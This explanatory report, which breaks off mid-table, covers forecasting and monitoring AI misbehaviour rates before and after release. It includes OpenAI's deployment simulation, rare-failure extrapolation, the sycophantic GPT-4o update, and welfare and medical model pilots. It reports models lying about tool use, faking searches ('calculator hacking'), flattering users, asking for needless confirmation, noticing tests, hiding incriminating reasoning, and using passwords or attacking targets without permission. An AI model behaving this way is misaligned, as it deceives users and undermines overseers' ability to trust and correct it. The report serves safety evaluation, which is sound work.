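A language model can write almost anything, and its developer has to estimate how often users will receive something false, dangerous or abusive. The misbehaviour rate is the share of a model's responses in real use that count as undesired under a fixed measure. In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published forecasts of this rate for 20 kinds of misbehaviour alongside the rates it later observed, so outsiders can see how accurate the forecasts were.

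### Why hard prompts do not give a rate

Developers usually test a model's safety with prompts they expect it to handle badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its recent models, describes a test set of real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, and notes that error rates on this set are "not representative of average production traffic". Such tests help developers find weaknesses and check whether a new model still has them, but they overstate how often ordinary users will encounter errors.

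Tests on hard prompts can greatly exaggerate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both rates for several OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 gave unacceptable replies to 29.4% of the hard prompts about harassment, but only about 70 in 100,000 of its replies in ordinary use contained harassment, a rate about 400 times lower. Dividing every test result by 400 would not correct the problem, because GPT-5.4 had an error rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts about non-violent crime, yet about 11 in 100,000 of its replies in ordinary use helped with such crimes.

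As a partial remedy, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying the share of test prompts on a subject that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations on that subject. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. In a public collection of chats, about 5 in 10,000 conversations concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. Multiplying gives estimated failure rates of about 1 and 7 per 100,000 conversations. This is better than comparing 2.2% with 4.9%, but it assumes that the test prompts on a subject are no harder than ordinary conversations about it. It also misses failures that begin with an innocent request, as when a model invents the result of a search.

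### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the problem by replaying real conversations with the new model before its release, a method they call deployment simulation.

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They pick user messages at random and delete everything that follows each one in its conversation. Random selection lets them estimate a rate because every message has the same chance of being chosen, whether it asks for a recipe or a weapon.

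The new model then writes the next reply. For example, if a user asked for the price of a train ticket and the old model looked it up, the new model might do the same or make up a number. Williams and colleagues simulate only this one reply. In early experiments, continuing the conversation for several turns did not make the estimates meaningfully better.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has named before, and the team adds any it finds to the list of known types. For each type, the team writes instructions for another language model, the grader, on what to count. The team then freezes the instructions so that nobody can adjust the definition to fit the outcome. If the grader marks 20 replies in 100,000 as lying about a tool, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

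After release, the team applies the same graders to the new model's real replies. It checks whether any type of misbehaviour was missing from the list, whether each known type became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were. Because the same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome, this comparison may not reveal their mistakes. A grader that misses half of all lies about tools would halve both rates, and the forecast would look accurate although the true rate was twice as high.

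Other organisations could use the same method. For example, a water company could replay old calls before changing the model behind its helpline, provided the callers had agreed to this use of their data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files, so the results apply more to ordinary chat than to office work. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern forbidden content, such as praise for extremists, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about tools.

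The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most informative because the team committed to them before seeing the outcomes, whereas it produced the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. It filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main findings use the second set, although a manager deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first.

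Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used changes in the hard-prompt scores, and the other used the previous model's rates as its predictions.

The simulation was much better than hard prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three launches, 13 rates for forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts for seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six failures were for extremist content, where every model had a test error rate of 0.0%, so the test could not show a change.

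But a forecaster cannot know in advance which rates will change by that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation got the direction of change right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. The size of the predicted change is a more practical guide. Going by the published figures, the simulation predicted at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten of them.

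The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
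| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three launches. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts can do well on both measures partly because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

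The formal comparison found no overall advantage over repeating the old rates. It gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted rate and k the observed one. The penalty is lowest when they are equal, and it tends to be larger for mistakes about common behaviours. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Three categories largely decided this result. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on invented facts, and its loss on calculator hacking made its total penalty higher. Twenty categories are too few to show that simulation is useless, but OpenAI has yet to show that it beats the forecast that takes the least effort.

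The evidence that the method beats hard prompts is also modest. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors, and both corrections made the method look worse. With them, its advantage over hard prompts is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The forecasts filed before release did not clearly beat either simpler method.

### Why the calculator forecast failed

Calculator hacking is OpenAI's name for a small deception in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so OpenAI could have detected it with this method before that release.

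For GPT-5.4, they predicted that the behaviour would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but it roughly tripled, to 35.2. The forecast was about 21 times too low and would have wrongly reassured OpenAI. At these rates, 10 million replies would contain 3,520 cases rather than the predicted 170.

To find the cause of the forecast errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Because the model and users were the same as in real use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as the software that runs the model or the tools it can call. They compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would still have been wrong by a factor of about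 2.5.

The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live service, and they say they have since corrected this. That is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But the researchers still have to show that the fix works on a new release, and they could diagnose the fault only once GPT-5.4 was in use.

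In the typical category, a single model's rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week than it changed between one model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI sometimes altered a model's instructions between releases. A forecast should therefore specify the weeks it covers, and the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

The team also predicted that no new type of misconduct would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and its audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new type that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that so far is that it detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

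### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some safety tests. A developer that relied on those results would underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use, however many prompts it tested.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional test as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. OpenAI reports that it gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The researchers also checked the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, which look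 for deception and similar misconduct, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of cases in real use.

Simulation is harder for agents, which may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased agent do this on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the systems' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. The judge was then wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

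OpenAI used this method on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. In 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, OpenAI found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, such as using a password without permission, and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a fall of 53%, with a margin of error from roughly 30% to 70%.

Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Serious misbehaviour still fell by 57% when OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement, though unwritten suspicion might. OpenAI identified misbehaviour partly by reading the models' reasoning, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the fall could therefore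 reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect, although deleting data or switching off a monitor would usually be visible from the actions alone.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their conversations. They had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with their rates in real use.

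The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to choose between two similar models. Williams and colleagues compared the two data sources directly and found that estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat estimates were right about which of two models misbehaved more.

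Estimates from public data were least accurate for behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors for these categories were about 37 times larger than for the others. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so a model has few chances in them to misreport a long piece of work.

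Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for the category of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A regulator could use public conversations to spot a large problem but would still need the developer's data to check its forecast.

### Failures too rare to sample

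OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation in 10 million, the chance of seeing at least one case in a million randomly chosen conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. But a service that handles a billion conversations a month would produce about 100 such failures in that time.

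In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a p of 1 in 1,000 will usually look harmless if tested once, but a developer who measures p can see that it is riskier than one with a p of 1 in a million.

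The researchers found that the highest values of p in a set of prompts tend to rise in a regular way as the set grows. To extrapolate, they convert each p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line with slope a and intercept b. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n reaches, the line gives:

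ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints the second formula with the sign of b reversed. The last step converts the score back to a probability:

p(n) = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and the worst has a p of 0.1%. A line through these two points has a slope of about −8 and an intercept of about −22.4. Extending the line gives a predicted p of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 2% for the worst of 100,000. A real forecast would use the ten highest scores, but it would still depend heavily on which prompts were in the test.

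Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 because some predictions were far off. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

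A model can also be dangerous when no single prompt works well. If n users each send one prompt, the chance that at least one gets the harmful answer is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a model misbehave, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts. When they started from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

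These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. Their largest test was also far smaller than the billions of messages that popular models receive. More importantly, the test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. The method is reasonable for estimating what happens when people send many more prompts of the same kind, but its results are not evidence that a model is safe against a new kind of attack.

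Other researchers have found ways to measure a small p with fewer answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that needs only 500 answers to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. The method alters the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The original's rate is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

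In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a rare event happens by breaking it into more common steps. To find how often a model writes an extremely long answer, they start with random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, and search for similar prompts whose answers are longer still. If a tenth of prompts pass each of four steps, the final rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. An estimate can require as few as 200 answers. However, the prompts are strings generated by a mathematical procedure, and the researchers caution that the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A developer would still need to know how often users write similar prompts.

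### The flattering GPT-4o update

Developers can also fail to predict a behaviour, even a common one, because nobody measures it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began to withdraw the update the next day.

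OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Its results on the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

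The users' reaction was particularly poor evidence here because people often like flattery. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have made it more agreeable. An overly agreeable model would also tend to score well in a trial that used similar ratings.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time before the release and that its published rules for model behaviour had a whole section against it. But the company had no way to count flattering replies and no limit above which it would delay the release. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to give more weight to testers' judgement.

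Deployment simulation might have caught the problem, since a reviewer could have compared the old and new replies to the same ordinary messages. But an audit would have had to count flattery as misbehaviour, and some of the harm may come from weeks of agreement, which a single reply would not show. Williams and colleagues did measure a related behaviour, encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence, but their forecast was too low. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 32.1.

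### Uses and abilities that past conversations lack

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI observed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Replaying recent conversations captures a gradual shift like this in what people ask fairly well, but it cannot include requests that people start making only after a release because the new model can do something the old one could not.

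Williams and colleagues accept this limit. Old conversations remained a good guide in their study because the GPT-5 models were similar enough to one another. They warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in what models can do. New tools, a major product change or a world event could also make past conversations less representative. Collecting more of them would not help, since conversations from before a model had a payment tool contain no mistaken payments.

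Developers have to test new abilities with invented tasks, and the results can depend heavily on the details. OpenAI reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Neither rate is a forecast for real use, because nobody yet knows how often users will set such tasks or how carefully they will word them.

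One way to forecast under these conditions is to separate familiar uses from new ones. Suppose the water company wants its helpline to start changing customers' payment plans as well as answering questions. Replaying old calls suggests that it will give seriously wrong answers in 0.1% of them. The company expects payment plans to make up a tenth of future calls. Its staff make 300 trial calls about them, and none goes wrong, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The overall rate could then be as high as:

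0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

More than half of that comes from the tenth of calls the company knows least about. The staff may also be easier to understand than real customers, or less upset about money, in which case even 1% could be too low. The company could learn more by offering payment changes to a few hundred customers first and having someone check every change before it takes effect.

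## Testing a system in a limited trial and monitoring it after release

The water company plans to offer payment changes to a few hundred customers first. This small live trial limits how many people a mistake can hurt. What the company learns depends on how it sets up the trial. Results from even a good trial cover only the weeks it ran, so the company also has to keep measuring after the full release.

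### Silent running, staged release and randomised comparison

In silent running, or shadow deployment, a new system processes real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on its outputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses of language models in clinical settings, because a hospital can check the model's accuracy on real questions without putting patients at risk.

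*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a silent run of a model that predicts who will become homeless. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people at risk, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the next year. Earlier tests had predicted about 20. With only 100 people, any true rate from about 15% to 31% would fit the result. The existing process gave rental assistance to only 12 people on the list, so it can't have changed many of the outcomes. Because so few received assistance, the run also couldn't show whether it would have kept the others housed, and the researchers planned a randomised trial to test this.

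Silent running also exposes technical faults that appear only under live conditions. In experiments on robot-control software, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults detected in new versions before activation, and silent running caught the other 40%. Unstable retries after a failed action appeared only in silent running. The proportions will differ for other software.

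The main weakness of silent running is that it can't show how people would react to a system's outputs, since they never see them. An employer can learn which applicants a new tool would choose, but not whether recruiters would follow its advice. The simulated conversations described earlier have a similar limit, because the user never answers the new model's reply.

In a staged release, the new system handles a small share of cases at first, then a larger share if the early results are good. Engineers often call this a canary release, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) explains. A staged release shows how staff and customers respond, but comparisons with the old process can mislead. For example, if an office starts with its simplest claims, the new system will look better than it is.

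An organisation also needs a procedure for returning to the previous version of a system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against full release until engineers have tested both this procedure and the monitoring. In the robot experiments, the procedure worked in only about 78% of attempts when the sensors were noisy.

A randomised comparison uses chance to decide which cases the new system handles. Chance also spreads other differences evenly between the two groups, so a large gap in outcomes probably comes from the system. This is the best way to measure effects on people, as in the Utah trial of pretrial scores. However, if the same caseworkers handle both groups, they may apply what they learn from the system to cases without it, which would hide part of its effect. Assigning whole offices at random avoids this but requires many more cases.

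### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a fraud tool flags two groups of claimants at different rates. If the true rates are 10% and 15%, the number of people it needs from each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average, 12.5%. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The trial needs about 685 people per group, or 1,370 in all.

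Detecting smaller differences takes far larger trials. To tell a rate of 10% from one of 12.5%, the office would need about 2,500 people per group. If one group makes up a tenth of claimants, the office would have to wait for about 25,000 claims. If it stops after 200 claims and reports "no significant difference", it has learned very little about whether the groups differ.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

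Amsterdam tested a welfare model on past applications, corrected a bias it found, and then saw a different bias in a live pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using results the city supplied, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the history of the project.

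Caseworkers in Amsterdam can send suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and they can delay payments that people badly need. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to eventually take over from caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. The city expected fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a problem. According to one document, the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

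Smart Check scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people receiving welfare. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

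The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure bias, the city used what it called the false positive share, which is the percentage of a whole group that the model flags wrongly. The false positive rate described earlier counts only people who should not have been flagged. The choice mattered less here than in some cases, because the first model did worse by non-Dutch applicants on both measures:

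| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

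### The correction and the public prediction

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators found problems in 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Giving each Western problem case a weight of 1.25 and each non-Western one a weight of about 0.83 makes the problem cases in each group count as 50. Swapping the two weights for the cases without problems makes those count as 50 in each group too. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate nationality with problems.

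In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the table's last measure grew, and Lighthouse Reports found in its own analysis that a bias against parents grew too. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, a group of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to drop several variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

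In spring 2023, the City of Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the national algorithm register. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in its automatic English translation, states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics" and that fewer people will face needless investigations. A pilot could test both of these public predictions, although neither included a number. The city left both statements in place when it last edited the entry in September 2025. The entry now marks the model as out of use but doesn't report what happened in the pilot.

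### The live pilot and the decision to stop

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

| Evidence | Nationality: whom it wrongly flagged more often | Sex: whom it wrongly flagged more often |
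|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The accounts differ on when the pilot ran and how it worked. The register dates it from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. In Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two. The register mentions an enforcement officer who checked the model's choices, so the accounts may describe different reviews. The difference matters because only an independent review of the same applications would show what caseworkers would have done.

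In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. Some staff wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024.

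Given the evidence available, the city was right to stop, because the model had failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce investigations. But stopping did not make the process fair, since the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Which explanations fit the evidence

The data suggest that the excess investigations happened because the threshold, which would have been easy to raise, was too low for real applications. This was probably because problem cases were much more common in the training data. In the pilot, the model made many more false accusations relative to the problems it missed, which is what a low threshold would cause.

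The reversal of the bias is much harder to explain. The reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally in tests, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the city overcorrected. Something else must have changed between the tests and the pilot. The bias against men also reversed, even though the city had not tried to correct it.

The scarcity of problem cases among real applicants doesn't explain why the pilot found a higher rate of wrongful flags among Dutch applicants either. The first model's figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in that test were worth investigating. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group in a similar test, which would be 35% of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the innocent Dutch ones. If only 10% of each group were worth investigating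 among real applicants, the same model would wrongly flag about 32% of all non-Dutch applicants and 24% of all Dutch ones.

Chance could have contributed to the difference between women and men. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. That gap of 2.2 points would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be a gap of 6.6 points, too large to attribute to chance alone. Lighthouse Reports has published the underlying counts, so other researchers can check whether chance explains the difference.

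Different people may also have applied in 2023, or investigators may have judged their applications differently. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged the same groups that caseworkers had, which may hint at the cause, but nobody has shown what the cause is. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for Lighthouse Reports, so small differences between versions deserve little weight.

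The city could have learned more about the cause of the bias from a randomised pilot. It could have randomly sent half of the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, then had investigators judge all the flagged applications and a random sample of the rest, without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. If caseworkers had shown the same bias that summer, the cause would probably have been the applicants or the investigators. If only the model had shown it, the city would have known to examine the model.

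### The Epic sepsis score

Medicine has an older case of a model that did worse in use than its developer's figures suggested. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with the sepsis score described earlier. In a 2021 study of about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found a lower AUC than Epic had claimed. At the alert level they tested, the score missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It raised alerts during 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

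A later study at the same university helps explain how a developer could report a better figure. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The score partly reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis, and a warning was least useful once they already suspected it.

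In 2022 Epic changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, according to the medical news site STAT. Alerts from the original score did speed up treatment in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022). Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for about half the patients, who typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The pharmacists' response may have mattered as much as the score, so a hospital without a similar arrangement could not assume the same benefit.

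### Monitoring after release

The cheapest thing to monitor is input drift, a change in the cases a system receives. It needs no information about whether the outputs were right. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index, which adds up this quantity for each type of case:

(live share − test share) × ln(live share / test share)

Suppose a benefits office uses a system to summarize files. In its tests, 70% of the files were typed and 30% were scanned handwriting, but after release the split is half and half. The population stability index, which measures how much the two splits differ, is 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and a value above 0.25 is a major change. A high value doesn't prove that the system is making more mistakes, since it may read handwriting well. The index can also stay low while the summaries get worse. If the law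 changes which disabilities qualify for a payment, the same kinds of files will arrive, but the summaries may leave out facts that now matter.

To measure errors, someone has to check a random sample of outputs. Suppose the office forecasts that summaries will omit a disability in 1 file in 200, and staff check 200 random files a month. They should find one omission in a typical month. If they start a review whenever they find four or more, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month, or one in five over a year. If the true rate rises to 4 in 200, they have a 57% chance of noticing in the first month and an 81% chance within two. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

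An overall error rate can hide a problem in a small group. If only 40 of the 200 files belong to claimants with a carer acting for them, staff could miss a large increase in errors for that group. They can check more files from that group and adjust for the extra files when calculating the overall rate.

Disparities can also accumulate over several steps. If one group passes each of three stages at 90% of another group's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the first group's overall success rate is only 73% of the other's (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment service using five years of real decisions, and follows disparities through the whole recruitment process and over time. It notes that few independent evaluations cover public systems in use.

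### Complaints, appeals and triggers

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor guide to how common a harm is. The City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council, reports 301 complaints about how the welfare department treated people from 2021 to 2023. Staff did not sort them further, and only four complaints since 2020 had "discrimination" in the subject description. This can't show whether discrimination was rare, because some applicants may not have recognised it and others may have described it in different words. An organisation should record which system and version each complaint concerns, and have someone read the text for problems that the categories miss.

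People harmed by a system they never used may have no obvious place to complain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes students in Almendralejo, Spain, who used an app to create fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures were not the app's customers, so a survey of its users would not have reached them.

Appeals give better evidence of mistakes because somebody re-examines each case, but only some people appeal. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In the first group, 100 people appeal and 40 win. In the second, 20 appeal and 8 win. Both groups win 40% of their appeals, but this doesn't show that the office treats them equally. The second group may have suffered as many wrong refusals as the first and lacked the time or advice to challenge them. Reviewing a random sample of each group's unappealed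 refusals would show whether this happened.

None of these measurements protects anyone unless staff act on them. The office should decide before release which results will trigger a response, just as it does for a forecast. Its list might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Measurement | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of claim files | Stability index above 0.1 | Test the system on 200 recent files of the type that increased |
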